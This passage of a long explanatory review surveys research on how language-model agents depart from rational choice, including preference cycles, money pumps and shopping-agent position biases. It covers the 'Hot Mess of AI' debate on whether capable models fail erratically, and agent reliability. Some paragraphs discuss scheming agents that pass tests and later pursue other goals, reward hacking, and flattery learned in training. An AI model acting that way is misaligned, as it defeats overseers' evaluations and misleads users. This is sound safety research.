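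They also tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments. With enough data, seven of them could make an agent's behavior more revealing than perfect rationality would, at least at some strengths. All the agents were simulated, so the experiments don't show how well this would work with people or language models, whose biases the observer would have to discover.

When Chan and colleagues wrongly treated a systematically biased agent as a softmax chooser, their inferences about what it valued could be worse than if they had ignored its behaviour. For instance, a short-sighted agent may head for a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond its planning range. An observer who assumes softmax choice then concludes that the agent values the small reward about as much as the large one. This mistake is consistent with the guarantee for softmax choice, because the short-sighted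 agent doesn't take its best action most often.

In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough. An observer who knew that the agent was short-sighted, but not by how much, still did better than one who assumed softmax choice. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorems, since an error that is disastrous for some goals may do little harm for most.

### Looking inside the agent

Examining an agent's internals could reveal some of what its behaviour doesn't. In the medical example, the observer would only need to find out what the agent's model predicts for patients on the second drug. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that learning a sufficiently capable policy requires learning how the environment works, and suggests recovering that knowledge to debug the agent. The argument depends on the agent being capable, because one can also fit beliefs and utilities to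 an agent that acts purely at random.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through small mazes. When a maze contained a key but no door, the key was useless, yet the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. The model could have been attracted to keys or mistakenly believed that it needed one. The researchers also trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Some moves that look like mistakes may therefore be reasonable given where the map places the model and the goal.

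In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same model to separate errors in an agent's beliefs from failures to act on those beliefs. They took the agent's beliefs from probes and inferred its values from its choices. They then divided its average loss into two parts: loss from not taking the best action given its beliefs, and loss from uncertainty about its position and the state of the maze. Over 3,194 decisions, reasoning before acting reduced the first part from 0.47 to 0.27 but raised the second from 0.21 to 0.31. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then tried to move that way.

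These figures still depend on an assumption about how the agent chooses. Okcu and colleagues assumed softmax choice to infer the agent's values, and the resulting model predicted only 45% of new actions after reasoning, compared with 25% for a random guess among four directions. Some of the agent's apparent failure to act on its beliefs may therefore be error in the inferred values. Information that a probe can read may also have little effect on the choice. When the researchers edited the agent's internal activity, they gained only limited control over its action.

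The model's written reasoning had more influence on its choice. When Okcu and colleagues inserted part of the reasoning from a different decision, the model's choice followed the inserted text. They also interrupted the model during its reasoning and made it answer at once. Its preferred action typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated a decision in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier, typically 523 tokens before. Someone monitoring the agent could use such interruptions to predict an action shortly before it happens. To predict behaviour in a situation the agent has not yet met, they would have to reproduce that situation in a test.

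## How language-model agents depart from rational choice

An observer can sometimes tell that an agent is not choosing rationally without knowing its goal. Maximising any utility function requires consistent choices, so an agent whose choices conflict is not reliably maximising anything. Economists and psychologists developed tests of consistency for people, and researchers now apply them to language models, often by asking a model to choose between two options thousands of times.

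### What the tests can show

A model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Transitivity tests check for cycles, in which it prefers C to A instead. Passing doesn't show that a model's preferences are good, since an agent that always preferred the worst outcome would also pass.

Revealed-preference tests detect conflicts between purchases. Suppose apples cost $1 and bananas $2 on Monday, and an agent spends $10 on two apples and four bananas when it could have bought four apples and two bananas for $8. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and it spends $10 on four apples and two bananas when it could have bought Monday's basket for $8. If its tastes haven't changed and it prefers more fruit to less, no utility function fits both purchases.

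Other tests change something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, or include an option that is worse in every respect. Because no ordinary preference would justify choosing the worse option, that choice is better evidence of a mistake than an unusual trade-off is.

Bias tasks are problems that people tend to get wrong. In the best-known one, people read about a politically active woman called Linda, and many judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Several teams gave tasks like this to language models in 2023 and 2024 and found some human-like errors. Even then the results dated quickly. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported in 2023 that intuitive errors seen in earlier models had disappeared in ChatGPT. A correct answer from a newer model is hard to interpret because the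 problem may have been in its training data, so new choice problems are more informative.

### A cycle and what it costs

Suppose an agent manages a company's cloud contracts. It prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $100 to switch to a supplier it prefers. It starts with A. A broker offers to move it to C for $100, then to B for $100, then back to A for $100. The company now has its original contract and $300 less, and the broker can repeat the cycle.

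Economists call this a money pump. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, warn that a counterparty could use one to take money from whoever the agent works for. However, an agent that remembers leaving supplier A an hour ago may refuse to pay to go back. The broker also has to know about the cycle, so a cycle that recurs is easier to exploit because it is easier to predict.

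An agent can lose money in a similar way even if its preferences aren't cyclic. Suppose it can't reliably notice losses of less than $5 and accepts half of the offers that would cost it less than that. A trader who offers it 100 swaps that would each cost it $4 can expect to make $200.

### How coherent the preferences are

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. But 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million triples, so a 1% rate would still mean about 200,000 cycles.

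A utility function fitted to these choices predicted the models' open-ended answers less accurately. When asked questions without a fixed pair of options, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. This keeps order from biasing the estimated preferences, but it also hides how order affects the model's answers. A model that always picked the first option would look indifferent between all outcomes. A user sees only one order, and may get less coherent choices than the pooled results suggest.

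Buchanan and Foster measured the effect of order directly by having twelve models choose among assets described by their expected return and risk, answering with a single token. The models ranked the assets consistently and almost never chose one that was clearly worse. But moving an asset to another position could change how strongly a model preferred it, and so could adding a third asset that was clearly worse than the others.

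These shifts visibly changed the choice only when the options were nearly tied, as expected from the softmax formula. Suppose changing the order lowers option A's score by 0.5 relative to B. A's probability falls from 95% to 92% if it was 3 points ahead, but from 55% to 43% if it was 0.2 ahead, which makes B the more likely choice. The models answered with a single token and could not deliberate first, so the results may not carry over to agents that reason before choosing.

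### Several rankings in one model

Smaller open models seem to be less coherent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared every pair of items within four lists of 50: jokes by how funny they were, cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people by which one a runaway car should hit. Some of GPT-OSS-20B's choices formed a cycle. It usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

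Chawla and colleagues tested whether chance could explain such results, using a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Choices based on a single ranking meet this condition if the same kind of random noise affects every item. On nearly every list, the models violated the condition by more than such noise could explain. The violations remained when the wording and order of the questions were held fixed.

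A model can break the condition and still have a single ranking. If its valuations of A and B vary little but its valuation of C varies a lot, it might choose A over B 99% of the time, B over C 63% and A over C 75%, while still ranking them A, B, C. Mazeika and colleagues allow for this by estimating the uncertainty of each outcome's value separately. But no single ranking with independent noise of this kind can produce a cycle like GPT-OSS-20B's.

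Chawla and colleagues propose that a model may switch between several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose it uses each of these a third of the time:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Over many questions, the model's majority preferences therefore form a cycle, each holding 67% of the time. An observer who knew the rankings could predict these frequencies, but not which ranking the next answer would follow.

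In the money pump, an agent that keeps one ranking throughout a conversation will refuse one of the three switches, so the broker collects at most $200. If the broker puts each offer to a fresh copy of the agent, two-thirds of the offers succeed and the broker keeps collecting.

The number of rankings that best described a model's choices varied by model and list. For Gemma 4 31B, it was only one on three of the lists but about three for jokes. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, it was nearly five for the car dilemmas, although the method is less reliable for that many. Some models' choices about half-lives also took several rankings to describe. Only one ranking of half-lives is correct, so the extra rankings must contain factual errors.

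### What shopping agents pay for

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. In one test the listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed the cheaper one in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o in more than 25%, while random choice would miss it in 87.5%. The newer GPT-4.1 still missed it in about 9% of trials when the discount was small. When one product's rating was 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o missed it in 71.7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in none. Agents made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger. Newer models generally did better, so the models of late 2026 probably fail less often than those tested.

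The researchers then varied positions, prices, ratings and labels at random, and fitted a softmax model to the choices. For Claude Sonnet 4, a product's score included:

1.224 (if it is in the top row) − 1.623 × ln(price)

Moving a product to the top row therefore offsets a price increase by a factor of exp(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1. The agent would buy a lamp in the top row for $106 as often as the same lamp in the bottom row for $50. The table shows how much a seller could raise the price after various changes without losing sales.

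| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Double the number of reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

Most of these effects could be reasonable. Ratings and reviews are evidence of quality, and a label from the shop might be too, although here the researchers assigned it at random. A preference for the top row could also be reasonable if shops usually put their best products there. But such a habit wouldn't explain why, within a row, GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. At least two of the three models must have been wrong about what a product's column indicates about its quality.

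Sellers can also take advantage of how an agent responds to product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. In a quarter of the tests, this clearly raised the product's market share, by as much as 23.6 percentage points. The agent's response is harder to call irrational here, because a better description may give the buyer useful information.

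### The margin below which choices look random

Bellot and colleagues' theorem about predicting a bounded agent used a margin λ, the lead an option needs before the agent reliably rejects the alternative. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, estimated such a margin for three models from 2024. Agents built on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B chose which group to join to answer questions on mathematics, facts and logic. Each agent had a score between 0 and 1 for each skill, and the researchers defined the value of a group of n agents as:

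v = (average over the skills of the best member's score) − 0.15 × n^1.3

The second term is the cost of coordination, and the members share v equally. The researchers compared the models' choices with these shares and defined each model's margin as the difference at which its rate of wrong choices fell below 50%. The margin was 0.15 for GPT-4 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.18), 0.14 for Claude 3 (0.11 to 0.17) and 0.22 for Llama 3 (0.18 to 0.26).

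A GPT-4 agent's share is about 0.57 if it works alone, 0.19 with one Claude 3 partner and 0.04 in a typical group of three. The drop from working alone to working in a pair is well above GPT-4's margin of 0.15, and the drop from a pair to a trio is about equal to it. The margins apply only to these units, so an observer can't use 0.15 to predict how GPT-4 would choose between two job offers or two medical treatments.

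The estimates are rough even for this task. Guo and colleagues also interpret the margin through the softmax formula with β = 1/margin. Under that formula, a model would choose the better group 73% of the time when the difference equals the margin, and more than half the time when it is smaller. These rates are inconsistent with a margin defined by a 50% error rate.

The models may also have based their choices on something other than the shares. Every agent does best alone under the formula, yet their groups averaged 2.1 members. Perhaps they favored partners with different skills. If so, some choices that look random or wrong by the formula may reflect a consistent preference.

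Guo and colleagues conclude that predictability matters more than optimality when agents work in groups, but the data can't show which of the two mattered. Groups settled down more often under prompts that made the agents' answers more consistent, but those prompts also brought the answers closer to the formula. Across the five methods compared, consistency and quality were almost perfectly correlated.

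### Mistakes an observer can anticipate

The agents' preference for certain positions in the mock shop was a systematic error, in that it recurred in the same direction. They showed it even when told to ignore position, and also when given a plain text list instead of a web page. Someone who had measured the preference could forecast how a new layout would change sales, but only for that version of the model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

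Attitudes to risk and delay can be regular too. All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster studied were risk averse, to different degrees, so an observer who knows which model a fund uses can partly anticipate the fund's portfolio. Risk aversion is not in itself irrational. Buchanan and Foster could also use further training to set a model's risk aversion to a chosen level.

Mazeika and colleagues found a less defensible pattern in how GPT-4o valued delayed money. Its choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum of money due in t months is worth:

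amount / (1 + kt)

If k is 0.1, then $2,000 in a year is worth $909 today, so the agent prefers $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further away, the $2,000 is worth $588 and the $1,000 is worth $455, so the agent prefers to wait for the $2,000. A year later, it will prefer the $1,000. An observer who knows k can predict this reversal, and a trader could charge the agent for switching.

Other departures depend on the prompt. When Guo and colleagues prompted agents to work through five steps, such as listing each member's skills and estimating the cost of coordination, agreement between repeated answers rose from 64% to 86%. In the mock shop, telling agents to put price first made them much more sensitive to price and reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" label. To predict such an agent, an observer needs to test it with the prompt it will receive.

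Incentives can have a similar effect. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports that rewards disrupted Claude Opus 4's stated preferences. Giving up a favourite activity for a reward can be rational, but the model also sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left, even though the environment displayed its balance.

### Are researchers using the wrong standard?

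Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi object that researchers judge language models by a standard other than text prediction, the task the models were trained for. If they are right, many of these failures are not real failures. They suggest that people would probably call a model boundedly rational if it printed its internal numbers instead of sentences.

The objection even applies to cycles. Suppose a model learned from many authors, split equally among the three rankings of A, B and C above. If it predicted the next author's choices perfectly, it would pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 67% of the time, which is a cycle. Chawla and colleagues suggest a similar origin for the rankings they found, since models learn from millions of authors and then from the judgements of many human raters.

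This objection explains the behaviour, but the company still loses $300 to the broker, even if its agent is good at predicting text. The objection matters more for deciding what to fix, because if a model is doing what its training rewarded, developers need to change the reward.

Many developers reward models for completing tasks. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, tried to measure how much irrationality remains when a model's training uses the same standard of success as its users. Their measure is the expected utility of ideal reasoning minus the expected utility of the model's actual reasoning. For mathematics and programming, they set the ideal to 1, so the gap is the share of wrong answers.

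The table shows the Tülu 3 8B model at three stages of training. The model first imitated example answers, then learned from comparisons between answers, and finally received rewards for answers that a program could check.

| Test | After imitation | After comparisons | After rewards for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
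| Recent competitions (MathArena) | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.992 |

After the last stage, the wrong answers in mathematics can't be attributed to a standard the model was never trained for, but they aren't all irrational either. Qian and He define the ideal as the best reasoning that any setting of the model's weights would produce, which is close to bounded optimality. They set this ideal to 1, which assumes that some setting of a small network's weights would solve every competition problem. Some of the gap may therefore come from a lack of capacity, which a larger model would reduce. GPT-5.5 had a gap of 0.43 on the same competitions, and stronger models have appeared since.

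For open-ended conversation, the choice of standard still makes a large difference. Qian and He used the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the ideal. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B's gap from this ideal was 0.40 when another model judged the answers, but only 0.12 when Llama judged them itself. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out a further mismatch: training on human approval can teach models to flatter users, which counts as success by the measure used in training.

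The objection therefore still applies to choices that training did not reward directly, such as which joke is funnier. It may also apply to some agents trained to complete tasks. For example, training that rewards a shopping agent for buying any suitable product gives the agent no reason to look for a 1% discount.

An agent's departure from a standard is hard to excuse when the user has stated that standard in the prompt. In a mock shop, the latest models could follow a shopper's instructions: they almost never failed when told to stay within a budget or buy a particular brand or colour. But they still favoured products at the top of the page when told to ignore position.

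## Whether more capable models fail more erratically

A shopping agent that favours items at the top of the page makes the same mistake on every visit, so an observer who has measured the habit can allow for it. Other failures are erratic and change from one run to the next. Very capable models might cause accidents that nobody could foresee individually if they mostly failed erratically, or steadily pursue a goal that nobody intended if they mostly failed systematically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the balance between these two kinds of failure in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

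### Splitting an error in two

Suppose an agent answers the same question many times. Let X be its answer on one run, m the average of its answers and y the right answer. The error on one run is X − y = (X − m) + (m − y). Squaring this and averaging over all runs gives:

E[(X − y)²] = (m − y)² + E[(X − m)²]

The cross term disappears because X − m averages zero. The first term on the right is the squared bias, or systematic error. The second is the variance, or erratic error. Error-incoherence is the erratic share of the total:

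error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The table shows four agents answering a question whose right answer is 0.

| Agent's answers | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| +2 or −2, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0 or 0.2, equally often | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

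The first two agents have the same mean squared error, but an observer who has seen a few runs can predict only the first agent's answer. The last two have the same error-incoherence, although one has a hundred times the error of the other.

### Where the question came from

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of Hägele's co-authors, raised the question in a 2023 essay. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume instead that a very intelligent system would pursue a single goal very consistently. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this because people seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, yet they keep changing their goals and undermining their own plans.

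He tested the idea with a small survey. Four people listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning roughly how well one fixed set of goals could explain each entry's behaviour. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

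This is weak evidence about AI. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have meant different things by the word. Sohl-Dickstein also noted that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so, because people understand fewer of the crow's reasons.

A less coherent agent can also be more effective. If one agent directs half of its 100 units of ability towards a goal and another directs a fifth of its 1,000 units, the second puts four times as much ability into its goal. A reader of the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, which criticises the 2026 study, gave Google as an example, since it is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees but is more capable.

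### Thirty attempts at every task

Hägele and colleagues replaced the raters' opinions with measurements. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current reasoning models in the summer of 2025, and collected at least 30 attempts at each task. There were three kinds of task:

- Multiple-choice questions, from a graduate-level science test (GPQA) and a test across many subjects (MMLU). The researchers varied the worked examples in the prompt as well as sampling repeatedly.
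- Coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works, determined the score.
- Safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected or having its goals changed. The target was the answer that the question's authors had labelled as safe.

In all of them, the erratic share of the error was larger when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding.

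Longer reasoning may not be the cause, because models also reason longer on harder questions. Accuracy in the experiments fell as the average length of reasoning rose. *Medmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern in medicine, where models of all sizes typically wrote more tokens on questions they got wrong. Difficulty could raise error-incoherence by itself. On an easy test, a model might answer 95 questions correctly every time and misread the other five every time, so all of its error would be systematic. On a hard test, it might get many questions right on some runs and wrong on others.

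To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into those longer and those shorter than the median for that question. On GPQA, the longer and shorter attempts were similarly accurate, but the longer ones had much higher error-incoherence. Coding tasks showed the same pattern when the researchers split attempts by number of actions.

This comparison shows that differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the whole effect. But a question may have one tempting wrong answer that takes little reasoning to reach and several others that take more. Long attempts would then disagree more with each other than short ones would, whichever model made them. Conflicting answers in a model's first steps may also cause it to reason for longer.

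A further experiment makes it less likely that longer reasoning itself causes more erratic errors. Raising the models' reasoning budgets through the developers' settings improved their accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally long and naturally short attempts. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets may help models backtrack and correct mistakes.

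Newer models also reason at length when they succeed. *HyperLogic* (2026), a test of logical reasoning in Chinese, sorted questions into three groups by how often seven recent models got them wrong. In all three groups, Claude Opus 5 typically reasoned for longer when it was right than when it was wrong. In the hardest group, its median was 73,400 tokens for correct answers and 9,500 for incorrect ones. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoned for longer when they were wrong on the easiest questions, but for longer when they were right on the rest. *HyperLogic* did not measure error-incoherence, but its results suggest that an observer shouldn't treat a long run as a sign of failure without knowing the model and the difficulty of the task.

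### Larger models and harder questions

The results for model size were less consistent. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU, grouping the questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter version reasoned about them. Larger models had less bias and less variance. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias, so the remaining errors became more systematic. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error. For example, if bias² falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while variance falls from 0.2 to 0.1, total error drops by two-thirds but error-incoherence rises from 0.33 to 0.5.

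The study's abstract emphasised that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* calls this emphasis selective, because in most of the experiments error-incoherence stayed about the same or fell as models grew. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. The researchers' revised blog post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, which fits these results better.

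One of the clearer increases in erratic failure with model size came from a toy experiment. Hägele and colleagues trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The networks predicted each step on a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped function as a string of digits. The researchers then ran each network for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the error. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

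The critical post argues that the smaller networks missed the bottom because they couldn't reach it, so their bias doesn't show what an agent with the wrong goal would do. The variance in this experiment also differs from that in the others because it came from the different starting points. Each network always chose its top-scoring token, so its path from a given point never changed.

### Averaging several answers

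Averaging a model's answers reduces erratic error (variance) but not systematic error (bias). Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers in the group, and bias stayed the same.

Suppose bias² and variance are both 1. Averaging four answers reduces the variance to 0.25, so total error falls from 2 to 1.25 and error-incoherence falls from 0.5 to 0.2. With 32 answers, total error is about 1.03, and averaging more answers cannot bring it below 1.

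Averaging works for questions because a model can answer the same question many times. An agent that has deleted a file or sent a payment usually can't undo it and try again, so a designer would have to average the agent's proposals before it acts.

### What the number leaves out

The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* originally used the word "incoherence" on its own. The critical post objects that readers will picture an agent with muddled goals, though the number measures only how errors vary between runs. One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. He distinguished this from how many errors a model makes and from whether its errors within a single run are related. The researchers later adopted "error-incoherence" and softened their blog post's claims about AI safety.

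Even under its new name, the measure can give a reliable model a much higher score than a broken one. The critical post gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which hardly ever errs but has an error-incoherence above 0.99. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. The researchers replied that they wanted to know what the remaining errors look like, separately from how common they are. They would also prefer the first model to one whose errors were mostly bias, because any wrong goal the first model pursued would probably differ between copies and over time.

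The reply assumes that a high score means that a model's failures differ from one another, and this isn't always so. Take a multiple-choice question, and write each answer as a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. A wrong answer differs from the right one in two places, so its squared error is 2. If the model is right in a share p of its runs and chooses option i in a share s(i), then:

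error-incoherence = (1 − Σ s(i)²) / (2(1 − p))

| Answers to one question with four options | Share correct | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 0% | 0 |
| Each of the three wrong answers equally often | 0% | 0.33 |
| Each of the four answers equally often | 25% | 0.50 |
| Right half the time, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 50% | 0.50 |
| Right 99% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 99% | 0.99 |

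The model in the last row fails in exactly the same way whenever it fails, but it scores 0.99 because its correct answers count as variation too. The researchers' main results use a related measure based on the logarithms of the models' stated probabilities, but they found the same trends with squared error.

The coding experiment has the same feature. For a single unit test, error-incoherence equals the share of runs that pass it. If every run fails the test, error-incoherence is 0, even if each run breaks the program in a different way.

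The critical post also says the study assumes that no agents scheme, meaning that they behave well during testing in order to pursue a different goal later. The researchers replied that a schemer fits their framework, because it would consistently bring about the same unwanted outcome, so its error would be mostly bias.

That would be true of an evaluation that included the moment when the schemer acts on its real goal. But if it behaves well in 1,000 tests, apart from a few accidental slips that vary from run to run, its measured error is almost entirely erratic, and the tests give no warning of what it will do afterwards. The safety questions don't solve this problem, because a schemer could give the safe answer when asked what it would do.

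### Do newer models repeat their mistakes?

Several studies of newer models address the narrower question of whether a model that gets a task wrong goes wrong in the same way each time. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from different documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate model, and 61% of its errors were on questions where it behaved consistently, taking no more than two different sequences of actions in ten runs. The figure for the older Llama 3.1 70B was 25%. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised no model's accuracy by more than two percentage points.

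On the hardest questions, about 30% of these consistent failures were correct answers that the automatic marker rejected because of their form, such as "and" in place of "&". But Mehta (2026), in *Consistency Amplifies*, found a similar pattern in coding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest accuracy and the lowest variance of the models tested, and 71% of its failures repeated the same misinterpretation of the task. That study had only ten tasks, with five runs each.

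Models can also be very consistent on short tasks. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual voters would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to the error for the group the models represented worst.

How often errors repeat depends on the model and the method. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) studied models that planned a sequence of tool calls by generating many candidate plans and taking a vote. In 25 cases, a wrong plan from Qwen3.5-9B beat an available correct one, and the same wrong plan won again in an independent run in 24 of them. When GPT-4o-mini used two different methods to generate candidates, the second method repeated the first one's wrong winner in only 5 of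 22 cases. Both figures come from tasks where a wrong plan had already won a vote, so they probably overstate how often errors repeat in general.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. This finding and that of Hägele and colleagues can both be true. Suppose a model without reasoning is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over three wrong answers. By the formula above, its error-incoherence is 0.6. With reasoning, it is right 80% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. Its error-incoherence rises to 0.8, even though its wrong answers are now identical. An observer trying to predict whether a second run will repeat a mistake should therefore look at the wrong answers separately.

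Agents can also become disorganised within a single run. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks, some of which would take a person more than two hours. They recorded a "meltdown" when an agent's recent tool choices suddenly became much more varied. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to these models' more ambitious strategies. This is closer to the everyday meaning of a hot mess, although an agent could also suddenly vary its tools because it has sensibly changed its plan.

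Khanal and colleagues also found that variance grew more with task length for stronger models. But they measured variance between tasks, so a model that always passed half of the long tasks and always failed the other half would have a high variance, even though its results never changed between runs.

An agent can behave erratically within a run and still produce consistent results. In *IDE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the second most consistent results of any model, but it lost track of earlier context in about three-quarters of its failed runs.

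### Accidents or a wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues see their results as some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AIs pursuing goals they weren't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

An agent that was very good at pursuing the wrong goal would usually know which action best served that goal and would take it every time. So if models mostly fail erratically on hard tasks, that is some evidence that they are not such agents.

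The evidence is weak, however, because bias and variance don't correspond neatly to wrong goals and accidents. A model that misreads a bug report in the same way five times makes a systematic error without pursuing an unwanted goal. An agent can also vary its actions while pursuing the same goal, as a driver might take different routes to the airport, so measuring only the actions may not reveal the goal.

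The researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect erratic failures. A language model is a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next according to some rule. Only a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems consistently optimise one fixed objective. The critical post replies that only a tiny fraction write grammatical English either, yet models do this very well because developers train them to. The researchers accept this and say they claim only that coherent optimisation takes work. Since developers are working hard to build agents that complete long tasks, the argument gives little reason to expect those efforts to fail.

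Sohl-Dickstein's side of the debate has a better argument from experience. AI researchers have often found regular relationships between a model's size and its error, and these have held as models grew far larger. They therefore trust measured trends more than thought experiments about superintelligence. But such forecasts need a stable trend, and the effect of size on error-incoherence varied between experiments. The trend with reasoning length was more stable, but it was measured on 2025 models, and nobody knows how difficult a given task will be for a much more capable model.

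The study's tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believed that the models' training objectives matched those tasks reasonably well. When training rewards the wrong thing, they expect systematic error to dominate as increasing capability removes other kinds of error. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about flawed training goals and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Even if the study's trends continue, a more capable model could consistently pursue a wrong goal that its developers mistakenly rewarded.

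## How consistent deployed agents are, and when they can be trusted

A user who delegates work to an agent needs to know how often it fails and whether she can predict which tasks it will fail. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90 of 100 tasks, and each success gains the user 1 while each failure loses her 10. The first agent always fails the same ten tasks, and the user knows which ones, so she doesn't delegate those and gains 90. The second agent fails ten tasks at random. If she delegates everything to it, she gains 90 and loses 100, so she would do better without it. She could also check every result before using it, losing 0.3 per check. If the checks catch every failure, she gains 90 − 30 = 60.

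The first agent's consistency helps the user only because she has a record of its past results. The first time she gave it the 100 tasks, she would have had 10 failures, just as with the second agent. If her tasks never repeat and the hard ones share no recognisable feature, she will keep getting 10 failures per hundred, however consistent the agent is.

### Measuring reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded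 the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request.
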